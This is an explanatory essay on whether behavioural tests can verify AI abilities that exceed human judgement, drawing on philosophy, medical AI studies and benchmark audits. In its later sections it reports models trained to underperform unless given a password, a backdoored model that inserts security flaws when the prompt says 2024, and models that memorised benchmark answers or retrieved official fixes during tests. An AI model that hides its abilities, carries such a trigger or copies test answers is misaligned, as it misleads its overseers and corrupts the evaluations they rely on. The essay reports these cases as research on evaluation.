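# Whether Behavioural Testing Can Verify AI Abilities That Exceed Human Judgement

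## What it means to verify an ability that people cannot judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is the practice of finding out what AI systems can do, mostly by testing them. A person or a program marks a system's outputs on a set of questions or tasks, and evaluators use the marks to draw conclusions about its abilities. Developers and regulators rely on these conclusions to decide whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use them to decide whether it can take over a piece of work. The practice developed when systems were weaker than the people who tested them. A radiologist, for example, could tell whether a program had read a scan correctly. Once a system surpasses the people marking its outputs, their marks become unreliable, and it is no longer obvious how a test could establish what the system can do.

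Inspecting a system's internals does not yet solve the problem, so for now the evidence is mostly behavioural. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute an output from millions or billions of numbers. An automatic training process sets these numbers, and no programmer wrote down what they mean. John Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a critique of current testing practice, describes how much labour it takes to reverse-engineer even a simple computation inside such a network. Burden adds that people might understand a superhuman system's method and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

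### Tests, capabilities and answer keys

A behavioural test, such as a school examination or a driving test, judges a system only by its outputs to chosen inputs. It measures performance, which is what the system did on one occasion, but people usually want to know about capability, which is what the system can do when someone asks and equips it properly. Burden illustrates the difference with mazes. A program that solves 80 per cent of a set of mazes may still be poor if the mazes are small. The size of the largest maze it reliably solves describes the program itself, and remains valid if the set of mazes changes.

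*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a regularity that shows up only across many similar items, since a single failure may come from an ambiguous question, random variation in the output or software that misread the answer. Results also depend on how the model is asked. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out of a model, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through further training. Elicitation means bringing a capability out with prompts, tools or more computing time. The distinction is less clear in practice, because testers often count some extra training as elicitation.

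Ground truth is the fact that makes an output right or wrong, whether or not anyone knows it. The answer key is what the testers wrote down as correct. If a quiz setter believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the key is wrong, and a contestant who answers "Canberra" loses the point. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, asks testers to state how they define a correct answer and how that definition relates to "any ground truth which exists". This wording allows for the possibility that some tasks have no ground truth.

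The evaluator is the person, program or model that marks the outputs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use the word more narrowly. They distinguish the annotator, who writes the key before the test, from the evaluator, who assesses the outputs afterwards. Testers need an evaluator in this sense only when no formula defines a good answer and nobody has prepared a key. The distinction is useful because human error can enter at either point. Even when a computer marks the answers without human involvement, every mark may still depend on what an annotator believed when writing the key.

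### Two senses of "superhuman"

Burden lists several meanings of "superhuman", including better than the average person, the average expert, any individual, or the whole of humanity working together. These meanings all compare results, but Burden is concerned with cases where no human can accurately verify a solution or where verifying it takes too many resources. Burden ties these cases to the most demanding comparison, the one with humanity as a whole, but one can easily occur without the other.

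People can sometimes check an answer that they could not have produced themselves. Nobody can factor an enormous number by hand, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Go programs outplay every human, but people can still use the rules to determine who won. An answer can also be impossible to check even though it took no skill to produce. For example, a program could guess how many fish are in the Pacific at this moment, and nobody could correct it.

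"Beyond human judgement" is therefore best used to describe outputs. An output is beyond human judgement when no available person can reliably mark it right or wrong. I say "available" because of Burden's point about the resources that checking requires. An argument that three specialists would need two years to check is beyond the judgement of anyone who has to act on it next week. Burden gives a program that finds breast cancer on mammograms as a difficult case, because even building the test takes expertise. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and in 2024 Burden judged that no existing approach dealt satisfactorily with systems that outperform the collective efforts of humanity.

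### Manheim's argument

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, describes what happens to a test as systems become better than the people who mark it. He argues that in many fields, "superhuman" systems, by which he means only those far better than the top humans, could arrive without anyone being able to tell.

His first example is set in 1970, with testers who want to track the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, an early program, already plays decently but cannot compete with grandmasters, so the testers ask grandmasters to grade its moves. For decades, better programs would have earned better grades. By the late 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, the method would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Ten years later the programs were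 all stronger than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless because a program would have lost marks for finding a better move than the grandmaster's.

Chess programs can be ranked without human judgement because they play one another. Manheim worries about fields where programs cannot compete like this. Suppose a program finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist sees one. The answer key consists of radiologists' readings, so the program is marked wrong, and if this happens often enough, it scores lower than a weaker program that agrees with the doctors. Someone could correct the key after the patient falls ill by going back to the old scan, but Manheim thinks this is unlikely.

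Some researchers test a program on old cases whose outcomes are now known. An April 2026 press release from BMJ Group, which publishes the journal *Gut*, describes REDMOD, a program that looks for pancreatic cancer in tissue texture on CT scans. Its developers collected scans from 219 patients whom radiologists had cleared but who were later diagnosed with the disease. REDMOD flagged 73 per cent of such cases, on average 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 39 per cent. If the researchers had used the original readings as the answer key, they would have counted every one of REDMOD's correct flags as a false alarm.

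The result needs some qualification. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the independent test set had 63 patients who were later diagnosed and 430 who were not, so 73 per cent comes to about 46 people. In a separate group of patients without the cancer, REDMOD cleared just over 81 per cent, so it wrongly flagged nearly one in five. It is also unclear how invisible these cancers really were. The American Gastroenterological Association's news item *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis* uses "visually occult" only for cases where an expert who looks again still finds no mass, not for those a radiologist simply missed. Yet radiologists flagged 39 per cent, so either the scans held clues short of a visible mass or some of those flags were lucky.

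In a much larger study, the key differed from the later record. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts. They mainly tested whether patients were diagnosed faster when a program moved suspicious X-rays up the queue, and found that they were not. To measure the program's accuracy, the researchers used radiologists' review as the standard, but they also recorded which patients were later diagnosed with lung cancer. Of these 558 patients, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal and the program as abnormal, and 22 had the reverse. Experts re-examined most of the disagreements, and 57 cancers were later diagnosed among the cases where they had found nothing that called for action.

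That is roughly the pattern Manheim describes, but it does not prove that the program detected tumours. Its output differed from the radiologists' reports on 30 per cent of all the X-rays, so some of those differences will, by chance, involve people who later develop cancer. A later cancer also does not show that any sign of it was visible when the X-ray was taken.

Manheim's next medical example is harder to answer. Suppose a program recommends a drug that doctors would normally rule out, and the program is right, but the doctors reject its advice. With the scan, the cancer grows whether or not anyone believed the program, so its answer can be checked later. If nobody gives the drug, there is no outcome to check. A clinical trial could supply one, but the people who approve trials must first find the treatment plausible, and their judgement of what is plausible is in question.

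### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose someone tests a system on a hundred questions that no person can answer, and reports that it "can" answer questions of this kind. The report could mean that the system got these hundred right, that it will get unseen ones right, or that this is the most it can do. People tend to confuse these three claims, and evidence for one may provide very little support for another.

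That the system got these items right is a claim about a finite pile of outputs. Burden's formula for the average mark comes, in simpler notation, to

$$\bar{m} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}$$

with N for the number of items in the test and m₁ to m_N for the marks observed on them. The sum is trivial. All the difficulty lies in the individual marks, and for outputs beyond human judgement someone has to find a source for them other than a person's opinion.

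A claim about unseen items concerns a different quantity, the average over everything that the system might meet:

$$m^{*} = \sum_{x} p(x)\, m(x)$$

Here x is a kind of item, p(x) is how often that kind turns up, and m(x) is the expected mark on it. The hundred marks are evidence about this average only so far as the hundred items resemble the later ones. Some doubt remains even with a random sample, because a system that fails 3 per cent of the time will get a hundred items in a row right about one time in twenty. If the later items are of a different kind, the earlier marks may not predict performance on them at all. Burden imagines a program that judges whether a film review is favourable by looking up the film's average rating online. It might score well on the test but would be useless on a restaurant review.

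The hardest claim to support is an upper bound, the claim that a system's ability goes no higher than a given level. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can, given enough effort, establish lower bounds by showing that a system has at least a certain capability, but cannot establish upper bounds. A failure shows only that one attempt failed with a particular prompt and set of tools. Burden makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. The system may still have faults even if the testers find none.

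Human marking also limits what a test can measure. In Manheim's chess example, if the top grade means full agreement with a grandmaster, no program can score above a grandmaster, however well it plays. The scores level off because the markers have reached their limit, but this looks the same as the program reaching its own. Manheim also notes that accident counts can show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but not whether they would stay safer at much higher speeds, because the cars keep to the speed limit.

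REDMOD's results provide better evidence on some of these claims than on others. The later diagnoses show whether the program was right about the patients in the study. The independent test set provides some evidence about new patients, although the developers say the program still needs testing on people whose outcomes are not yet known. It is also unknown how much more a better program could extract from the same scans.

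### Four ways to check an output

When people cannot score an ability by judging it, the score has to come from something else, and there are fairly few options. One is a contest. A spectator who could never run the distance can still see who finishes first, though the race shows only who was fastest among those who ran. Another is to wait for a later event. A forecast of rain on Saturday can be scored on Saturday if someone recorded the forecast.

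A mechanical check applies a fixed rule, as when a shopper adds up a receipt again. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the arithmetic of a drug dose as a medical example. The strictest kind is a formal proof, a mathematical proof written in a language that lets a program check every step. But a rule covers only what someone has managed to write into it. A person has to use judgement to decide whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit, such as a drug the patient had stopped taking because of side effects. An AI model can make that judgement instead, but then someone has to find out whether the model judges well.

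Of these checks, only human judgement fails simply because the system has become better than the person marking it. The cases below are ordered roughly by how much of the checking can be done without relying on people, starting with the most. A thought experiment and the recent history of AI benchmarks come first because they concern what any score can show. The next cases are abilities that can be checked against crashes, game results and later events, followed by proofs that a program can check. The last is work that only people can evaluate, with whatever help they can get.

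## Block's lookup-table machine: what passing and failing a test show

A check can establish that an output is right without showing how the system produced it. Ned Block illustrated this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies on a tape. The method matters because systems that give the same right answers now may behave differently on later questions.

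### A machine that looks up its replies

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block, a philosopher, thought human judges were too easy to fool. He described a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program picked out "father" and asked what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

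To keep judges' gullibility out of the argument, Block supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. He then considers the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. By "intelligent" he means that the system thinks or reasons at all, a lower standard than being clever.

His machine has this capacity. Its programmers begin with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. The programmers keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and record these on tape. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded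 strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences. It does nothing else for the whole hour. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

He gives no figures for the size of the tape, but a variant of the machine makes them easy to work out. In this variant, the programmers store a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge can choose from n sentences at every turn and takes k turns, the number of stored replies is

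$$n + n^2 + \dots + n^k$$

and the last term makes up nearly all of it. Suppose the judge chooses from only 1,000 sentences, far fewer than English allows, and takes 50 turns in the hour. The last turn alone then needs 1,000⁵⁰ replies, or 10¹⁵⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even with one reply stored on each atom, the programmers would run out of atoms at the 27th turn, about half an hour into the conversation. Cutting the judge's choice to 100 sentences still leaves 10¹⁰⁰ replies.

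Block only has to show that the machine is conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a system could have all the right behaviour and still not think, then behaviour does not settle whether it thinks. He also gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who judged him by his moves would take him for a genius, though he read about the trick in a comic book. Both boards show the same game, so he will either draw twice or win one and lose one. If either grandmaster leaves, Jones has to choose his own moves.

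The same thing happens to the machine when the hour is up. Its tape has no replies for the sixty-first minute, whereas a person who has talked sensibly for an hour can carry on. The programmers could have made a two-hour tape, but a one-hour test could not distinguish it from the one-hour tape. For anyone interested in capability, this matters more than the dispute about whether the machine thinks. The machine can hold a conversation for an hour, but the pass becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict what the machine will do outside the test conditions, because that depends on how the machine passed.

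Block accepts that a computer programmed by people could be intelligent. He says a machine built to learn and to solve problems would show an intelligence of its own, just as children's intelligence is their own although their parents helped to produce it. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block also accepts that intelligence could work differently from how it works in people, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds work on quite different principles. His objection to behavioural tests requires only one kind of process that produces the right behaviour without any thought.

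Not all philosophers accept this. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent. This would help testers, who can observe behaviour. But Block stipulates that the machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, so the fault would have to lie in some other aspect of its behaviour.

### Shieber's reply: the tape would not fit in the universe

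Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that passing a Turing test can rule out a lookup table with a tiny chance of error, as long as the system has to exist in the physical world. He traces the idea of the lookup machine to a sketch that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956. He accepts that such a machine is conceivable, so a pass cannot prove intelligence by logic alone.

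Shieber begins with a stricter standard for intelligence. A system must be able to reply sensibly to anything without its storage growing exponentially with the length of the conversation. A lookup table cannot do both. Block had considered the objection that his machine grows this way, and had amended the definition of intelligence to exclude such growth. But he held that a conversation could not reveal whether a system met this requirement, because it concerns the inside of the machine. Shieber thinks a conversation can reveal it indirectly.

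His method comes from interactive proofs, a technique in computer science in which a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions and accepts a small, known risk of being wrong. He explains the statistics with a dartboard that represents all possible conversations. A red region of unknown size represents those in which the system replies sensibly, and someone throws darts at the board uniformly at random. If three out of four darts land in the red region, it may still be small, but if 75 out of 100 do, it is very unlikely to cover less than half the board.

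Shieber says that a system has a "general capacity" if it handles more than half of all possible conversations. The tester draws k conversations at random and passes the system if it handles more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a system without the general capacity passes is then less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

With 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. The slip does not affect the argument.)

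Even with one entry for every atom in the universe, a lookup table could complete at most one in 10⁷⁰ of the 50-turn conversations described above, because there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of questions and each needs its own final reply. A system with the general capacity completes more than half. Such a table would probably fail the first conversation in the random test, so a system that passes the test almost certainly has a capacity that no physically possible table could have.

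The argument depends on several assumptions about the test:

- The conversations have to be long. With 1,000 choices at each turn, three turns need only about a billion replies, which would fit on a laptop.
- The tester has to draw them at random from the whole space of possible conversations. Human judges tend to ask what people usually ask, and a builder who could guess their questions would need a much smaller table.
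- Someone has to be able to tell whether each reply is right. For outputs beyond human judgement, this is exactly what testers lack.

Despite his paper's title, Shieber uses interactive proof only as an analogy and does not claim that the Turing test meets the mathematical definition. He says he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument might still show the test to be insufficient. His statistics rule out a giant table but not a compact program that relies on shortcuts. If such a program works in 80 per cent of all conversations, it will usually pass, and it has the general capacity as Shieber defines it.

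His defence works least well for the tests that people use most often. A lookup table for an hour of free conversation is physically impossible, but a published benchmark has only a few hundred or a few thousand short questions, and a table of answers to these would take up almost no space. A system trained on the answers may contain something close to such a table.

### Pseudointelligence: intelligent enough for whom?

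A judge who can talk for two hours will expose a machine that fools every one-hour judge. So it may be a mistake to ask whether a system passes without saying who is testing it. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, make the evaluator part of the definition. They start from a coin toss that decides who goes first in a game. The toss is random enough if the person calling it can only watch, but not if they have sensors that measure how the coin left the thumb and a computer that can predict how it will land. Computer scientists call a source of numbers pseudorandom relative to a class of observers when no observer in that class can distinguish it from a truly random source.

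Murty and colleagues carry this over to abilities. They represent a capability by an ideal source μ, which gives acceptable answers to every question. An evaluator e questions either this source or a model g, without knowing which, and then accepts or rejects. The evaluator fails to distinguish the two, within a margin ε, if

$$\left|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

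Suppose an evaluator accepts the ideal source 98 per cent of the time and the model 95 per cent of the time. If the allowed margin is five points, the model counts as having the capability as far as this evaluator can tell. Another evaluator, who asks follow-up questions, might accept the ideal source just as often but the model only 40 per cent of the time. Both results can be true, because each describes a pairing of model and evaluator.

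The full definition applies to methods of building models. A training method produces a model from examples of a capability, and a second method produces an evaluator from separate examples. The first method is "pseudointelligent" relative to the second if, for every capability in a stated class, the resulting evaluator very probably cannot distinguish the resulting model from the ideal source. If testers instead derive the evaluator directly from the trained model, passing its test does not support a claim of intelligence, though Murty and colleagues allow that such self-evaluation can be useful for other purposes.

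Murty and colleagues also conclude that when developers put more examples and computing power into a model, they should put more into the evaluator as well. A fixed set of questions and answers is a limited evaluator, since a model can match the recorded answers by learning simple shortcuts. The paper leaves any proof of how much stronger the evaluator must become to later work. Its definition also assumes a supply of correct examples from which to build the evaluator. Where nobody can produce them, the definition explains why a verdict needs an evaluator but not how to get a good one.

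### Why a failure does not show an inability

A failed test shows that the system gave a wrong answer, but it does not set an upper bound on what the system can do, usually because the test may not have drawn out an ability the system has. Barnett and Thiergart think tests cannot supply such a bound.

Researchers have measured the effect by hiding abilities they know a model has. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, discusses two such experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good worked examples often restored the full ability without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues suppressed abilities in two ways. Better prompts restored them on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only further training restored the ability of one model. Someone who had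 tried only prompts on that model would have reported that it could not write the code.

These researchers could tell that their elicitation had succeeded because they knew how well the models had performed before. With an ordinary system there is no such comparison, so nobody can tell whether they have tried enough prompts or done enough training.

### A limit on the evaluator's side

Mahran argues that even perfect elicitation would leave another obstacle, which lies in the evaluator. His theory starts from the fact that every person or program treats some different inputs as the same. For example, someone who cannot distinguish red from green has to sort a red apple and a green apple that are otherwise identical into the same basket. Mahran assumes that everything an agent does depends on its inputs only through what it perceives of them, so it has to respond in the same way to any two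 inputs it cannot tell apart. These groups of indistinguishable inputs make up the agent's partition.

The evaluator and the system under test each have a partition. If the system separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates, it can work out from its own perception what the evaluator perceives. In symbols, if P_A(s) is what evaluator A perceives of an input s, and P_B(s) is what system B perceives, there is a function h such that

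$$P_A(s) = h\big(P_B(s)\big) \quad \text{for every input } s$$

The function h discards distinctions that the evaluator does not draw, but no function can restore a distinction that the system has lost. If the system cannot distinguish two inputs, it gives both the same reply, and when no reply is acceptable for both, it fails on at least one.

Mahran turns this into an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. In a simplified version of his example, the inputs are four worked solutions to a mathematics problem. Two end in the answer 3 and two in the answer 8, and in each pair one solution has valid reasoning and the other has a flaw. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it cannot tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer. Four systems try to pass the test.

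| System | Solutions it cannot tell apart | Echo tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | None | 4 of 4 |
| Reads only the answer | The two 3s, and the two 8s | 4 of 4 |
| Reads only the answer, and sees every 8 as a 3 | All four | 2 of 4 |
| Reads the reasoning, but sees every 8 as a 3 | The two valid ones, and the two flawed ones | 2 of 4 |

The system that reads everything can return each solution unchanged. The one that reads only the answer might always reply with a valid solution that ends in the right number. The evaluator looks only at the number, so it gives both a perfect score. This shows that both systems can tell a 3 from an 8, but not whether either can follow the reasoning. The two systems that misread the 8 each score two out of four. The evaluator can't tell from these scores that one of them can spot flawed reasoning, which the evaluator itself cannot do.

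A perfect score shows that the system draws every distinction the evaluator draws, but not how many more it draws. Mahran calls this the one-sided bound. He proves that no other test the evaluator can mark would reveal more about what the system can tell apart. Harder questions and better prompting do not help, because they do not change what the evaluator can see.

A second evaluator who reads only the reasoning would help. Together, the two can distinguish all four solutions, and the system that reads only the answer now passes just two of the four tests. An extra evaluator is useful only if it notices something the others miss, so running the same judge ten times adds nothing. There is some evidence that real judges differ in this way. Mahran cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which changing the judge changed a benchmark score even though the answers were the same. He also cites Goel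 and colleagues, who found that an AI judge gives higher marks to a model whose mistakes resemble its own.

The grandmasters in Manheim's chess example face the same limit, and they could not detect it from the results, because full marks look the same whether or not the evaluator can make fine enough distinctions for the task. Asking the system about its own limits does not solve the problem. It can report tasks it has failed, but if two inputs look identical to it, it cannot tell from their appearance that they differ.

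Failing the echo test shows that the system confuses some pair of inputs, but only if the system was trying to pass and knew which replies the evaluator would treat as equivalent. Otherwise, the failure sets no upper limit on the system's ability. No behavioural test would detect a system that exactly imitated a weaker one, however skilled the evaluator.

The theory comes from a recent single-author preprint, and its guarantees depend on demanding conditions. The system must give the same reply to the same input every time, which excludes systems that remember earlier questions. A system that replies randomly may pass by luck. Mahran calculates that a system that confuses two inputs has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on both, which falls to at most 1 in 1,024 if the evaluator tries each input five times.

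The evaluator also has to try every input, which is feasible with four solutions but not with 10¹⁵⁰ conversations. Shieber's random sample would show that a system handles most inputs, but it could easily miss the one pair that the system confuses. Mahran acknowledges that trying every input is infeasible but does not work out how many an evaluator would need to try.

His results also concern what a system can tell apart, which does not establish what else it can do. A photocopier would pass the echo test because it returns every page it receives, but it cannot do mathematics. A system must be able to tell a valid proof from a flawed one to mark proofs correctly, but it might distinguish them and still give both the wrong mark. A system that could pass in principle might also be unable to compute the replies it needs. The theory explains why tests give lower bounds rather than upper bounds,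 but it does not provide a way to measure either.

### Looking inside the system

Anyone who could open Block's machine and find the tape could expose it without a clever question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review attempts to do something similar with neural networks through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. Researchers examine the network's internal numbers and alter them to see whether the output changes. Without altering them, researchers might find that a piece of information is present in the network and wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

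Much like Block's argument, the case for this work starts from the point that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that will fail in new conditions. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

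In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers, to predict whether the prompt had triggered the bad behaviour. The probes scored above 99 per cent on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks triggered cases above the others, where 50 per cent is chance. They detected the behaviour but did not remove it. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could check the probes' predictions against the truth, which testers can rarely do.

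Barez and colleagues list "verifying the absence of a capability" among the tasks that most require examining a model's mechanisms, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They caution that current methods are limited. Researchers may find one computation that contributes to a behaviour without being able to say whether others produce it too. Most methods for tracing computations explain how a model produced a single token (a word or part of a word), but the abilities that matter often involve long sequences of tokens.

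Mahran's theory adds a more basic difficulty, because a probe has a partition too. If a probe gives different readings for a valid and a flawed solution, the network must represent them differently, but if the readings are the same, the network may still distinguish the solutions in a way the probe misses. Identical readings prove that the distinction is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation it reads. Someone who opened Block's machine could read the whole tape, but researchers cannot yet tell what their probes of a large network have missed.

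## FrontierMath, SWE-bench and METR's task suite: when tests no longer measure the strongest systems

Nobody can yet determine a large network's abilities from its internal numbers, so developers mostly compare systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Experts write the tasks and decide which answers are correct. This works well while the systems make many more mistakes than the experts do. In 2026, the best systems scored close enough to the top of several well-known benchmarks that the experts' own mistakes and the limits on how hard a question they could write began to matter.

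### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 is a small group of exceptionally difficult problems. A model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Software gives one point if this matches the recorded answer and none if it doesn't, regardless of the model's reasoning.

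Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem. When Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised a thorough human review and, on 12 June, released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total. In Tier 4, the errors affected 19 of 50 problems.

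The estimates of 5 and 42 per cent may count different things, and a problem can contain an error even if the answer in the key is right. Still, the mathematicians had missed many errors. The correction raised all the models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements. This suggests that the errors had lowered all the models' scores to a similar degree.

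Even an error rate of 5 per cent causes trouble near the top of the scale. Suppose 5 per cent of a key is wrong. A perfect system scores 95 per cent, because it loses a point wherever the key is wrong. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent, if its own mistakes never happen to match the key's. To separate two expected scores p₁ and p₂ at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, each system has to answer about n questions:

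$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

With a flawless key, the scores would be 100 and 99 per cent, and the same formula gives about 380 questions, which is still more than the 338 problems FrontierMath now has. Even 4,400 questions is too low for a reliable test, since a test of that size would miss the difference about half the time.

The formula assumes that each system gets its own random draw of questions. If both answer the same questions, both lose the same points to the wrong entries in the answer key, and about 400 questions are enough. But the tester then needs the results for each question, and developers often publish only a percentage. Adding questions doesn't help if a system has learned the key, including its errors, because it would score 100 per cent, five points more than the perfect system.

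### When the key is a program

Programming tests seem less exposed to this problem, because running the code shows whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject a different repair that is just as good.

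OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

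In one of these tasks, users of a programming tool complained that its diagrams ignored the type labels in their code. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests begin. Another task describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

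OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark built in a similar way, after recommending it as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

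The percentages from the three audits are easy to misread, because the auditors chose what to examine in different ways.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which a filter flagged | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | At least 27% or 34% |

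The 59.4 per cent figure for SWE-bench Verified applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be about 84 per cent, and the leading model had already reached 80.9 per cent. The audit was also likely to miss tests lenient enough to accept an incomplete repair, because o3 would tend to pass them and the engineers would then not have reviewed those tasks.

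When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for lenient tests, engineers identified them as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while agents did so in only 4.1 per cent. An audit that relied on the agents would therefore have missed many cases where models got credit for unfinished work.

The pass rate also suggests that some passes were undeserved. The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means that it passed 587 tasks. The engineers considered all but 482 tasks broken, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these. In the rest, the model met requirements that the engineers thought unreasonable, through luck, good guesswork or having seen the answer.

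### Systems that have seen the answers

A model can learn a test's answers during training, because developers train on huge quantities of public text and code. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project the task came from, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

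OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to extract the answers from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could vary its prompts over 15 turns, and another model judged how much the replies revealed. All three systems reproduced parts of some tasks or their official repairs. Gemini gave both the description and the repair of a task from its identification number alone. Like Block's machine, these models had stored some of the answers. The experiment shows that they had seen particular tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

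A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Cursor, which makes programming tools, studied this in June 2026 (summarised in Hyrax 2026, a software vendor's blog). Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the official fix from the web or the project's own history in 63 per cent of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. When Cursor blocked these sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

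The model used retrieved repairs on about 55 per cent of all tasks, yet its score fell only 14 points without them. It could apparently pass most of those tasks some other way, although it may have remembered some of the repairs from training. A run in which the model copies the answer is therefore poor evidence of whether it could solve the task itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of such copying.

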